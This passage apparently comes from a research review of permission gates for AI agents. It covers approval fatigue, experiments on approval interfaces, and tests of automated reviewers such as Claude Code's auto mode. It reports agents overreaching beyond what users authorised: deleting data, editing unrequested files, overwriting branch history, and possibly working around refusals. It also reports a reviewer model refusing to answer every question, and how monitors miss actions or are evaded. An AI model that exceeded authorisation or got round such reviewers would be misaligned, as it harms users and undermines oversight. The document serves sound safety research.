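People's settings are stronger evidence of fatigue, or at least of impatience. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing rule that allows some shell commands without asking. Five percent had a rule that allows any shell command, and another 43% had one that allows anything run through an interpreter such as Python. 62% of users had either bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began in bypass mode.

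A rule that always allows an agent to run Python removes the approval requirement for almost every type of action, as unrestricted shell access does, even though the rule sounds narrow. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of users within OpenAI had set rules this broad. One user's settings always allowed Codex to start another copy of itself with the protections turned off.

This is a problem for gating by action type as much as for requiring approval of every action. If the software asks too often, or sorts actions by command instead of consequence, users may replace its separate gates with a single permissive setting. But these rules concern shell commands, so they do not show that people would also turn off a gate that appeared only for payments and deletions.

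Anthropic published the figures to support a change to its own product. From 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on its main individual and team plans use an automated reviewer by default. Approval rates and settings from before that date therefore describe a choice many users no longer face.

### What practitioners say they would allow

Telemetry records what people clicked but seldom why they clicked it. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, published in October 2026, Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Respondents said which requests they were more likely to grant, which they were less likely to grant, and which they would never grant.

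| Request or circumstance | Response | Share of 107 |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only access | More likely to grant | 98.1% |
| Deleting files | Less likely to grant | 69.2% |
| Deleting files | Would never grant | 23.4% |
| Sensitive data | Would never grant | 61.7% |
| Email or other personal information | Would never grant | 58.9% |
| Root access, which gives full control of the machine | Would never grant | 56.1% |
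| Controlled or isolated environment | More likely to grant | 82.2% |
| Clearly bounded scope | More likely to grant | 81.3% |
| Request that doesn't fit the task | Less likely to grant | 67.3% |

The first six rows support different rules for different action types. Among practitioners, 76.6% said they already check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully than other requests. After an agent in a confined environment asked to delete the computer's main drive, one interviewee preferred to carry out any justified deletion personally.

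But the answers don't support letting agents read everything. At least 64 of the 107 respondents must have said both that they were more likely to grant read-only access and that they would never grant access to sensitive data. Read permissions therefore need to separate sensitive data, such as medical records, from public information, such as timetables. Going by their stated preferences, many of these people would object to the ChatGPT setting that allows all reading in a connected mailbox.

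The last three rows suggest that a rule based on action type alone needs qualification. Isolation and a bounded scope made about four in five respondents more comfortable, a larger share than were wary of deletion. Backups and version control also made one interviewee more comfortable, because they let a programmer restore a deleted file. Salerno and colleagues therefore recommend that a permission request show whether and how the user can undo the action.

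Whether an action fits the task is harder to build into a fixed rule. One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but it changed others as well. Another gave an agent full permission, and it added extra files and edited the README, the document that introduces a project. Both agents stayed within their permissions, so a rule that checked only the action type and the folder would have allowed the changes. Another interviewee, debugging with Codex, refused several requests and then noticed that the agent had stopped asking but kept working. The interviewee couldn't tell whether it had found an acceptable alternative or a way around the refusal.

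The survey also provides direct but self-reported evidence of fatigue. Of the respondents, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% skim them, and 20.6% approve by default. A third reported becoming less careful over time, which Salerno and colleagues consider a likely underestimate. One interviewee "stopped caring" after seeing many similar requests, and another complained of having to click something every ten seconds. These accounts are a reason not to treat 50 past approvals as consent to a fifty-first action, because the user may have given them while tired or late for a deadline.

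The researchers recruited volunteers through professional contacts, social media and referrals, and more than half of the respondents worked in Sweden or Brazil. These percentages therefore can't be generalized to all programmers, or to people who use agents for other tasks such as booking flights. "More likely to grant" is also a relative judgement, so the 98.1% does not mean that nearly everyone would let an agent read without asking.

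### Opinion polls on payments

The practitioners' survey does not cover payments, but consumer polls do. YouGov found that 56% of Americans would not let an AI shop for them at all, and another 24% would insist on approving every transaction. Only 10% would allow purchases above $25 without approval, so at most that share would let an agent buy the Lisbon flight on its own.

Yet ConsumerAffairs' *Survey shows most Americans would trust AI to shop for them* (2026) reports a poll by the marketing agency Croud in which 69% were open to purchases without approval for each transaction. The wording of the question may explain part of the gap, since someone who would let an agent reorder batteries but not buy a plane ticket could still say yes to buying "something" without approval. Routine purchases attracted the most trust in Croud's poll. In Ipsos' *How Americans feel about AI shopping agents*,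 most respondents wanted the final say over transactions and would restrict agents to smaller purchases or brands they had approved beforehand.

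## Experiments with people who approve or deny agent actions

In an experiment, researchers write the agent's requests themselves, so they know which ones a person should refuse, unlike researchers who study usage logs. They can also vary who decides, what that person sees and when the agent asks.

### A simulated day under three permission designs

In August 2026, Yan had 113 people in the United States supervise an imaginary assistant through one day of email, travel and errands. Yan excluded anyone who worked in the software industry. The assistant took the same 18 actions for everyone. Eleven were necessary for the day's tasks, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport or replying to a dinner invitation. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading the user's bank transactions to help with the trip's budget, when nobody had asked for either.

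Each participant used one of three designs:

- Under per-action approval (34 people), the participant allowed or denied all 18 actions.
- Under automated review (44 people), a model let eight actions run and passed the other ten to the participant.
- Under standing rules (35 people), the participant chose "allow", "ask" or "never" before the day began for each of four action types: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and accessing private information. Five actions, such as looking up the travel time to the airport, fell outside these types and ran automatically.

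The standing rules come closest to gating by action type, and they gave the weakest protection. People who judged every action blocked 59.6% of the overreach, compared with 53.9% under automated review and about 39.6% under standing rules. After adjusting for the particular actions and their order, Yan estimated that standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less than per-action approval (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points less than automated review (3.2 to 25.8). After correction for the number of comparisons in the study, the gap from per-action approval remained statistically significant, but the gap from automated review narrowly did not.

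Yan's full comparison is not properly randomised. The software first assigned people to the designs at random, which left 34 and 44 usable participants in two groups but only 16 in the group with standing rules. Yan then recruited 19 more for that group alone. The original 94 participants show the same pattern, with gaps of 25.0 and 19.0 points, but such an uneven split would be unlikely if everyone had an equal chance of each design. More people may have abandoned the version with rules, and those who stayed may have been more easy-going.

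The result for automated review is also weak evidence about how well automated reviewers perform. Yan had the model judge each action once, before the experiment, and it escalated all seven overreach actions. Overreach therefore ran in this group only when a participant approved it, and a reviewer that missed some of the seven would have done worse.

The table gives the share of participants who approved each overreach action when the software asked them.

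| Overreach action | Per-action approval | Automated review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88.2% | 84.1% | 100.0% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35.3% | 50.0% | 61.3% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35.3% | 36.4% | 58.6% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35.3% | 40.9% | 65.2% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 20.6% | 29.5% | 48.4% |
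| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32.4% | 38.6% | 61.3% |
| Read private messages | 35.3% | 43.2% | 73.9% |
| All seven | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

Some of these approvals are reasonable, because a user may welcome an action that goes beyond the task. Nearly everyone let the assistant call the airport, a sensible step before a flight. Excluding that call lowers the overall approval rates to 32%, 40% and 61% but does not change the ranking of the designs. Permanently deleting a work record that nobody had asked the assistant to touch is harder to defend, yet a third of the people who judged every action allowed it.

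### Why the standing rules let more through

Participants mostly used their rules to postpone the decision. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Sixteen of the 35 people chose "ask" for all four action types. The 35 participants faced 245 overreach actions in total. "Never" rules blocked 31 of these, "allow" rules let 15 run, and "ask" rules left the other 199 for participants to decide. Participants approved 133 of the 199 when asked, which accounts for most of the 148 overreach actions that ran under standing rules.

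This explains where the overreach got through, but not why these participants were so much more permissive than the others. People under per-action approval also had to decide on all seven actions and refused most of them.

Selection may be part of the explanation. Participants who forbade access to private data never saw a question about private messages, so those who did were probably more relaxed about privacy to begin with. But selection can't explain everything, because 54% of all 35 participants, including those whose rules decided for them, ended up letting the assistant read private messages, compared with 35% under per-action approval and 43% under automated review.

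Haste doesn't explain it either, since participants with standing rules took about nine seconds per question, slightly longer than the eight seconds under per-action approval. Setting rules may have made people feel they had already dealt with the risk. Yan did not test this idea, and participants' ratings of how much control they had did not differ reliably between the designs.

Some participants also approved actions they had earlier said an assistant should never take. Before the simulated day, all participants read short examples and said whether an assistant should take such an action, ask first or never take it. In 56 cases, a participant with standing rules answered "never" to an example, set the rule for that action type to "ask", and then encountered the matching action. Participants approved the action in 24 of these cases. A specific request with a price and a plausible purpose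 may look more reasonable than the same idea in the abstract.

### When "never" worked

The 16 "never" rules stopped every action they covered, but how well they worked depended on the action type. Ten people forbade access to private data. Both private-data actions in the script were overreach, so these rules blocked 20 overreach actions and none that the day's tasks required. The other six rules, on spending, sending and deleting, blocked 11 overreach actions and 11 required ones. For example, one of these rules would block the lounge pass but also the traveller's ride to the airport.

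If all 35 people had forbidden access to private data, they would have blocked 54% of the overreach, about as much as the group with automated review. But in real tasks, such a ban would often stop useful work, because an agent needs the user's calendar to plan a trip and has to read email to answer it.

Yan's experiment is therefore evidence against gates in which users write broad rules and can leave every hard case for later. It doesn't show that checking by action type fails. Yan didn't test the simplest version, in which users write no rules and the software always asks about spending, sending, deleting and private data. The session was also too short for the main expected benefit, saved time, to appear. Standing rules reduced the number of questions from 18 to 10.9 per person, but participants spent about half a minute setting them, and their total time was not reliably shorter. The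 setup time would hardly matter with hundreds of actions a day.

People might be more willing to give an agent standing permission if that permission covers less. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) reports a small study in which 16 people tried two permission systems on tasks with files, commands and messages. In the ordinary system, "Always allow" covered everything a tool could do. In the other, it covered a limited range, such as reading files in one project folder, and the software prompted them again when the agent went outside that range. Participants chose "Always allow" in 46.3% of their decisions under the limited version and in 13.3% under the ordinary one. They also wrote 48 prohibitions in their own words, and the software correctly enforced 45. It couldn't interpret a few vague ones, such as "don't touch my photos".

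However, these people committed mainly to permissions, and the study did not compare how many harmful actions they stopped under each system. The study supports Yan's suspicion that "ask" was popular partly because four categories were too coarse. Yan suggests that software could also propose narrower rules based on repeated decisions and let the user confirm them. For example, a rule could allow messages to one recipient but still require approval for messages to new recipients.

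### What the request shows

When a person has to decide, the contents of the request affect the decision. In November 2026, Hossain and colleagues published an experiment in which 80 unpaid volunteers judged 12 requests each. Twenty people used each of four interfaces. Half the requests were legitimate. The others broke the user's instructions, either openly or only in combination with earlier steps, as with the invoice rows sent to the auditor.

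| Interface | What it showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact action | Also the precise inputs, such as the file and recipient | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Chronological log | Also the user's original instructions and all earlier steps in order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
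| Consent ledger | The same facts as the log, arranged around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The consent ledger shows the original instruction at the top and, just above the buttons, a sentence that connects the proposed action to its history. In the invoice case, this sentence mentions the raw rows but not whether sending them is a violation, so the reviewer still has to compare the action with the instruction.

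Nearly three-quarters of the fall in unsafe approvals, 22.5 of 30.8 points, came from giving people more information. Hossain and colleagues cannot separate the effect of the log from that of the user's instructions, because the same interface introduced both. Outside an experiment, users often remember what they asked for, so seeing the instructions may help them less than it helped volunteers who were judging someone else's task.

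The remaining 8.3 points came from organising the same facts differently, but this effect is uncertain. After adjustment, the ledger reduced unsafe approvals by an estimated 7.9 points compared with the log, with a 95% credible interval from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. There is somewhat better evidence that the ledger made decisions faster, by about five seconds each. The ledger made no difference for violations that depended on a chain of several steps, as users of each interface approved seven of 30.

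Clearer presentation may not lead to better judgements. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) redesigned an agent's record of its work to list the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The 12 people who tried it found errors faster, but their final judgements were hardly more accurate, and they felt more confident in the agent when they had missed an error. They often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's general approach looked reasonable. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, volunteers' confidence matched their accuracy slightly better with the ledger than with the log. But both experiments are small, and Hossain and colleagues did not test what happens when the ledger's own sentence is wrong.

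Warnings can also work better when they interrupt the user. In *Are You Sure?* by Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), with a fixed disclaimer on the screen, only 2.7% of people noticed that a compromised agent was deceiving them, compared with 17.2% when an alert interrupted their work. The alerts helped most when people could easily check the agent's output, and much less with travel itineraries.

The value of a better prompt also depends on how rare harmful requests are. Suppose that ten requests in 1,000 are harmful and that people behave as they did in Hossain's experiment. With the conventional prompt, they would stop 4.5 of the ten and wrongly refuse about 83 legitimate requests. With the ledger, they would stop 7.6 and wrongly refuse about 140. That is about 19 more wrongful refusals for each additional harmful request stopped, and people would also spend twice as long reading every request.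 This may be worthwhile for bank transfers but is not for calendar entries, which is an argument for reserving the fuller display for certain action types.

### The ledger's records as an automatic gate

An automatic gate can also use the file histories behind the ledger to block actions without a person. Hossain and colleagues tested this with two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, on tasks with and without planted attacks. Their monitor is the software that keeps and checks these histories. The gate blocked any action that the monitor classified as a violation or could not assess.

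The gate reduced the number of attacked runs with unauthorised actions from 52 to 6 of 120 for one agent and from 58 to 7 of 120 for the other. Each agent completed only four fewer of its 120 harmless tasks with the gate. In a separate test, the monitor detected 107 of 120 violations (89.2%). It detected 95% of the violations that were evident from the proposed action alone and 86% of those that depended on earlier steps.

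When the researchers removed the monitor's record of earlier steps, its detection of cumulative violations fell from 86% to 20%. When they removed the comparison with the user's instructions, detection fell to 37.5% and false alerts tripled. A gate that only checks whether an action is of a sensitive type, such as sending a file, would have neither the record nor the comparison. This is the clearest experimental evidence that the type of action should determine where a check takes place but cannot provide all the information needed for the check.

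The gate stopped a larger share of unsafe actions than volunteers using the best interface did. The comparison is loose because the monitor and the volunteers were tested on different cases. The monitor also had the advantage of a complete and trustworthy record of the agent's actions. When the researchers withheld part of that record, the monitor detected only 64% of cumulative violations, and because the gate blocked whatever it could not assess, the agent completed only 77% of its harmless tasks. An office where staff also move files by hand would routinely give the monitor an incomplete record. Attacks designed to evade the monitor reduced detection to 75%.

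Hossain and colleagues propose that the monitor block clear violations and pass uncertain cases to a person with a note of what is missing. They did not test this combination. It would make better use of people's time, but the cases that reached them would be the hardest.

### When to ask during a task

The timing of an approval request can be a problem, as can its contents. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) studied where to place confirmations within a long task. They first watched eight people use commercial agents. When the final result was wrong, the users typically looked through the steps from the start until they found the first error, told the agent how to correct it, and waited while it redid every later step.

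Their model chooses the points for confirmation that minimise the expected time for this whole process. Suppose the user has verified every step up to step i, and the next check comes after step j. The expected remaining time is

T(i, j) = C + P(no error) × T\*(j) + Σ P(first error at m) × [D(m) + R(m, j) + T\*(m − 1)]

where the sum runs over each step m from i + 1 to j. C is the time the user needs to confirm the result, D(m) the time to trace the error to step m, and R(m, j) the time to correct it and redo steps m to j. T\*(k) is the shortest expected time to finish once the user has verified everything up to step k. The software works backwards from the last step to find the best schedule.

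One experimental task shows the trade-off. An agent fills a shopping cart in eight steps, gets each step right 87.5% of the time, and needs 20 seconds to redo a step. If it makes its first error at step 2 and the user checks only at the end, it has to redo seven steps, which takes 140 seconds. A check after step 4 would reduce this to three steps and 60 seconds, but it would save no redo time if the first error came at step 8.

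Zhou and colleagues tested the schedule with 48 people, each of whom supervised simulated agents that shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. Tasks took an average of 229 seconds with intermediate checks, 13.5% less than the 265 seconds with a single check at the end. Tasks with early errors took about 29% less time and those with errors in the middle took 2% less, but those with late errors took 4.5% longer. Each confirmation took 38% less time because people had only a few recent steps to review. Thirty-nine of the 48 participants preferred the intermediate checks.

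The result measures efficiency, not safety. The model assumes that an agent can go back and redo a step, which is possible with a shopping cart before payment but not with a sent email. It also schedules fewer checks for more reliable agents. For a 16-step task, it places a check after nearly every step if the agent gets 70% of steps right, but only one, at the end, if the agent gets 99% right. On the Lisbon trip, that single check would come after the agent had paid, written to Maria and deleted the hotel booking.

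Zhou and colleagues recognise the problem and suggest mandatory checkpoints for high-stakes actions in future systems, whatever the agent's estimated accuracy. A gate by action type would provide these checkpoints. The schedule could then add checks where they save the most rework. For example, a check after the agent picks its dates could catch a wrong week before the agent compares 30 fares for it.

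A checkpoint also helps only if the person can see that something is wrong. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with a coding agent. They readily noticed faults that made a test fail but often missed silent ones, and they were often highly confident when they missed them. Participants in Zhou's experiment could find the planted errors, such as a missing item in the cart, by looking at the screen.

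### Invented stakes and short sessions

Nobody in these experiments could lose anything by approving the wrong request. Yan's participants received $10 whatever they let the assistant buy, and the private messages it asked to read did not exist. Participants may have been less careful than they would be with their own bank account, or more careful because they knew someone was studying their answers.

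Harmful requests were also far more common than in ordinary use. They made up seven of Yan's 18 actions and half of Hossain's requests, and six of the seven tasks that each of Zhou's participants supervised contained an error. Participants who had just caught one bad request had reason to look for another. In Anthropic's experiment with Claude Code, paid testers refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands, whereas Hossain's volunteers refused 45% of unsafe requests even with the plainest prompt. The tasks were too different for a direct comparison, but the gap is a reason not to treat any of these rates as typical.

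A session of 11 or 20 minutes also cannot show how people behave after months of requests. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) examines records of people reviewing agent-written code in real projects. The approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points between the first and last tenth of a reviewer's experience. Later code changes were no smaller than earlier ones. Approval of human-written code fell over the same period, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general. As with the approval rates for Claude Code, the rise could reflect either carelessness or well-founded trust.

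## Tests of software that decides which actions need approval

Software that sorts tool calls by action type can let through an action it should stop, or stop an acceptable one. It might mistake the Lisbon fare for a routine change to a booking, so the agent pays without requesting approval, or mistake a flight search for a message to an outsider and interrupt the traveller unnecessarily. Tests therefore report both a miss rate and a false-block rate. The miss rate is the share of actions the software should stop that it lets through, and the false-block rate is the share of acceptable actions that it stops.

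### Recognising the type of an action

Yan's prototype labels each tool by its consequences, based on the tool's name, description and list of inputs. A tool may need several labels. A calendar tool, for example, can create events, delete them and send invitations. Three people independently labelled 120 tools from the same information. Yan refined the model's instructions on 20 of these tools and tested the prototype on the other 100. It chose the right main action for 90.0% of the test tools, but the right full set of action labels for only 69.0%.

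Yan then simulated users who forbid one type of action. The software let through 14% of the tools in the forbidden category and stopped 4% of the tools outside it. When it referred low-confidence labels to the user, it let through 11% of the forbidden tools and interrupted the user unnecessarily for 7% of the others. The referrals did not catch mistakes the software made with high confidence.

The test deliberately included ambiguous and high-stakes tools, so the error rates for ordinary tools are probably lower. But a wrong label has lasting effects because the software stores it. If the software labels a hotel's "modify reservation" tool as editing, every cancellation through that tool will get past a ban on deletion until someone notices. Participants in Yan's user study didn't encounter such errors because Yan had checked the labels beforehand.

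A model that also reads the details of each call has more information to use. Beno (2026), in *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*, tested 24 models on 2,643 invented tool calls. Every call had to pass 23 rules, each describing one property, such as permanently deleting data. With one-sentence rules, the eight leading models detected 85% to 90% of the hazards but would have interrupted 12% to 32% of harmless actions, because any of the 23 rules could raise a false alarm.

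Adding examples and counterexamples to the rules raised the detection rate of one model, Jev 1.14, from 89.3% to 98.2% and cut its needless interruptions from 77 to 12 of 252 harmless actions. The model cost less than a twentieth of a cent per call, far less than paying a person for half a minute. Although Beno sells a product of this kind and language models wrote and labelled the test cases, the experiment suggests that software can recognise most consequential types of action if someone defines them carefully.

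### How Claude Code's auto mode decides

Recognising a deletion doesn't reveal whether the user wanted it. Auto mode, the permission mode in which an automated reviewer replaces most of Claude Code's approval requests, has to judge both. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), it is now the built-in starting mode on every plan. It handles a proposed action in this order:

1. Fixed rules that forbid an action or require approval for it apply before the reviewer sees anything.
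2. Actions that change nothing, such as reading or searching files, run at once. So do actions that the user has allowed through a narrow rule. Auto mode sets aside broad permissions, such as one for any Python program.
3. Edits to files inside the project also run without review, on the grounds that a developer can inspect them later through version control.
4. Everything else goes to the reviewer, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project. Its first stage gives a one-word answer and leans towards blocking.
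5. If the first stage objects, a second stage considers the same material again, this time reasoning before it decides.

When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code asks the user how to proceed.

The reviewer reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results that tools return. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent could not argue the reviewer into a bad decision, and it removed the results because they may contain an attacker's instructions. But this also means the reviewer can't tell whether the agent found a job number in a list or made it up.

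Auto mode has more than 20 block rules, in four groups:

| Group | Examples | What matters besides the action type |
|---|---|---|
| Destroying or leaking | Mass-deleting cloud storage, sending internal data outside | Whether anyone can recover the loss, and who receives the data |
| Weakening security | Switching off logs, changing the agent's own permissions | Whether the target is a safeguard |
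| Crossing trust boundaries | Running code from an outside source, using a service the user never named | Whether the user or company trusts the source or destination |
| Bypassing review or affecting others | Releasing software to customers, changing shared jobs | Who owns the target, and who relies on it |

The rules therefore combine the type of action with its target. An agent may upload code to the branch it is working on, but not directly to the main branch. The reviewer checks these rules and a short list of exceptions, then checks what the user authorised. It should treat anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorised, so a request to "clean up my branches" does not permit a mass deletion.

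### Missed consent and obvious danger

Anthropic tested auto mode on three sets of actions. Auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls by the company's employees. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data and 17% of 52 real cases of overreach, which Anthropic calls overeager actions.

The 17% miss rate is uncertain because it comes from only 52 cases, about nine of which were misses. Even if the cases were a random sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 9% and 30%. Anthropic took them from sessions in which an employee refused an action or someone flagged it afterwards, so the sample is not random and excludes overreach that nobody noticed.

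Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented to it. In one case, a user asked Claude to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and Claude tried to overwrite the branch's history. The reviewer detected the overwriting but treated the request as permission for it. The same problem arises when a traveller tells an agent to "sort out the hotel", which may or may not include cancelling the old booking.

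Some of the misses come from the second stage. On its own, the first stage missed only 6.6% of the overeager actions, but it blocked 8.5% of the ordinary calls. Anthropic accepted more misses in exchange for fewer interruptions, and did so for every kind of action that reaches the reviewer. A company could instead let the stricter first stage decide on payments and deletions, where a miss does more harm, and use the second stage only for other actions.

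Auto mode's false alarms can outnumber its correct blocks even if it stops only 0.4% of harmless calls. Suppose one call in 1,000 is overreach. In 100,000 calls, auto mode would stop 83 of the 100 overreaching ones and about 400 harmless ones, so five blocks in six would be mistakes.

Anthropic replaced one permission request in each of 1,053 sessions with a clearly dangerous command. Its paid testers refused only 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89%. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, whereas auto mode's rate stayed level. Because the danger was obvious, the test barely addressed the problem of consent.

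Other tests measure how well the reviewer stops attacks. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, planted synthetic attacks in recorded coding sessions. Auto mode's miss rate on them fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic gave the reviewer more context, such as whether a code repository is public. In another evaluation, by Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attempts to hijack a Claude model through hidden instructions succeeded in auto mode. This is weak evidence that the reviewer works, since on average only 0.09% succeeded without one. Codex's reviewer reduced the success rate of attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% to 5.83%.

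### AmPermBench

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a much harder test of consent in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. Their benchmark, AmPermBench, has 128 requests to cancel computing jobs, delete old branches, restart services or remove stored files. Many requests are vague, and permitted targets appear alongside forbidden ones with similar names. An answer key lists the targets the user has authorised.

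Claude attempted 253 actions that would change something, and 142 of them went beyond what the answer key permitted. Auto mode allowed 115 of those 142, a miss rate of 81.0%, and blocked 22 of the 111 permitted actions.

The exemption for files inside the project caused part of the failure. The test projects kept records of jobs and stored items in ordinary files, so editing a file could have the same effect as running a deletion command. The agents made 93 such edits without review, and 51 of them went beyond what was allowed. Checking deletion commands did not protect the records, just as checking one of ChatGPT's routes to a mailbox did not protect the mailbox.

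The reviewer also did badly on the 160 actions it checked, missing 64 of the 91 forbidden ones (70.3%) and blocking 22 of the 69 permitted ones (31.9%). When the stakes were higher, auto mode's overall false-block rate rose from 9.2% to 34.8%, but its miss rate fell only from 88.1% to 74.7%. It became more cautious but not much better at telling permitted targets from forbidden ones. Claude completed 32.8% of the tasks safely with auto mode, compared with 29.7% with no permission checks.

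Ji and colleagues stress that their 81.0% does not contradict Anthropic's 17%, because they designed every request to fall near the limit of what the user had authorised. The simulated projects may also have encouraged file edits, since agents edited files when they couldn't find the usual command. A model judged the individual actions, and a person who checked 50 of its judgements agreed with 44.

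### What happens when the user states the limits

AmPermBench's answer key is open to question. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, ran the benchmark in newer versions of Claude Code, Codex and the Chinese coding agent Qwen Code. The three reviewers approved 54%, 93% and 80% of the forbidden actions, respectively. But 132 of the 143 forbidden actions broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent's tools had returned. For instance, a user asked the agent to remove old files without saying whose, and the answer key permitted removing only the user's own.

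A careful person reading the same request would not have known the rule either, but could have asked. Yang and colleagues therefore added a sentence to each request stating its limits, for example that it covered only files in the development area that belonged to both Alex and one named component. They then had each product's reviewer judge the same recorded actions again.

| Reviewer | Forbidden actions approved, original request | With limits stated | Permitted actions blocked, original request | With limits stated |
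|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Both kinds of error fell, which a change in strictness alone could not have achieved. The agents improved even more, with none proposing a forbidden action in 384 complete reruns with the limits stated. That fits *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026), in which 55.8% to 67.8% of agent runs on tasks with incomplete instructions crossed at least one boundary. Many apparent reviewer failures therefore begin with incomplete instructions to the agent.

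The added sentences came from the answer key, so they were complete and correct, but a busy user's sentences would not always be. Some errors remained even with the added sentences. Codex's reviewer rates authorisation and risk separately. In one run with the limits stated, it rated 30 forbidden actions as poorly authorised and of medium risk, but approved 16 of them, nearly always citing their small scale or reversibility. Users can forbid actions that are easy to undo, so a gate that relies on reversibility needs a separate rule about permission.

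Codex did much better in OpenAI's own tests. Trębacz and colleagues report that its reviewer, then running on a different model, denied 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions. Yang and colleagues also had the reviewer check changes inside the sandbox, which Codex normally allows without review.

### Commands that hide their effects

Even complete instructions don't help if the reviewer can't tell what a command will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a standard command for clearing temporary files. What it deletes depends on a file in the project, so the same command can delete temporary files in one folder and the source code in another.

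One test used 102 pairs of tasks. Each pair had a dangerous task, in which an innocent-looking tool deletes or overwrites a protected file, and a matching task in which the tool is harmless. Without any approval check, 71.6% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. Auto mode reduced this only to 62.7%, though its reviewer ran on an OpenAI model in this test instead of Anthropic's own. With CARE, a checker that starts from fixed rules and refers hard cases to a model, 69.6% ended in harm.

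Wu and colleagues' system, Caper, runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace, gives a model a short report of what changed, and restores the earlier state if the model rejects the changes. Harm fell to 7.8%, and Caper blocked only 1.0% of the harmless twins. When the same model had to predict the effects instead of observing them, it prevented about as much harm but blocked 61.8% of the twins.

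This comes close to literally gating by consequence, since the check happens after the consequence is known but before it becomes permanent. Like any sandbox, it works only for effects it can contain. Caper could detect that a tool for tidying the traveller's documents erases the itinerary, but it couldn't test the payment or the email this way.

### Cursor's percentages

Cursor's reviewer resembles the others. Cursor's *Auto-review Run Mode* explains that calls on an approved list run immediately, calls that can be sandboxed run in a sandbox, and a model decides on the rest. The reviewer can open files in the workspace before deciding, so it can read a program the agent wants to run.

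Gomes and McPeak, in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, report that Auto-review blocks around 4% of the actions that reach its reviewer, which are a small share of all actions. They also report that about 7% of chats include at least one interruption, which leaves out blocks after which the agent found another way without asking the user. They compare the 7% with the roughly 40% of actions that were previously blocked for some corporate customers, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because the 7% is a share of chats.

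These figures, like users' approval rates, are not error rates. Cursor tested its reviewer on 6,122 labelled examples from about 12 hours of its developers' sessions and on synthetic dangerous cases, but Gomes and McPeak don't report a miss rate for either set. Their figures show that the reviewer interrupts people less, but not whether it protects them.

### Fixed rules and model reviewers

A fixed rule gives the same answer every time, so a user can test it before relying on it, whereas a model reviewer can give different answers about the same action. In Yang and colleagues' tests, Claude Code's reviewer missed 13, 10 and 16 of the same 24 forbidden actions across three rounds. Yan had the tool classifier label ten difficult tools ten times each, and five received different action labels across runs, while the labels for ten clear tools never changed. Cursor tells users that its reviewer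 is not a security boundary and recommends the approved list for strict control.

In Yan's test on all 120 tools, the model identified the main action of 90.0%, compared with 78.3% for keyword matching. A model reviewer can also connect a program the agent wrote earlier with the command that now runs it, whereas a rule about the command checks only the command's name. The reviewer loses this advantage when a call never reaches it, as with the file edits in AmPermBench, or when the harm is in code it hasn't read.

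Fixed lists and models both need upkeep. Lists need new entries as tools and commands appear, and Anthropic concedes that its list of permissions too broad for auto mode will never be complete. A model can classify a new command without a new rule, but someone has to specify which repositories and storage the company trusts. Cursor had to relabel its test cases whenever it changed the categories of behaviour it wanted to catch.

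Replacing the model can also disrupt a working system. When Yang and colleagues replaced Claude Code's usual reviewer with the stronger Claude Opus 5.5, the new model refused to answer all 197 second-stage questions. Claude Code treats a refusal as a block, so the number of permitted actions wrongly blocked rose from 23 to 134, out of 224.

Anthropic has since combined the two approaches for leaks of code and secrets. Under its "hard denies", the model still has to recognise that an action would send such data outside, but it may not approve the action even if the user seems to have asked for it. The model tested well at recognising these actions but badly at judging consent, so here it does only the first. A user who wants to send the data has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

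## Incidents in which agents deleted data

Researchers who test reviewers and approval prompts choose the actions themselves. Incidents come from ordinary use, where nobody planned the mistake and the loss was real. The same six questions apply to each of them:

- Which action did the harm?
- What had the user authorised?
- Did a gate cover that action?
- Did software enforce the gate, or was it only an instruction to the model?
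- Did anyone reverse the effect?
- Would a gate on that action type probably have stopped it?

The last answer is always a judgement, because nobody can rerun the incident with a gate in place. The table gives short answers for four cases.

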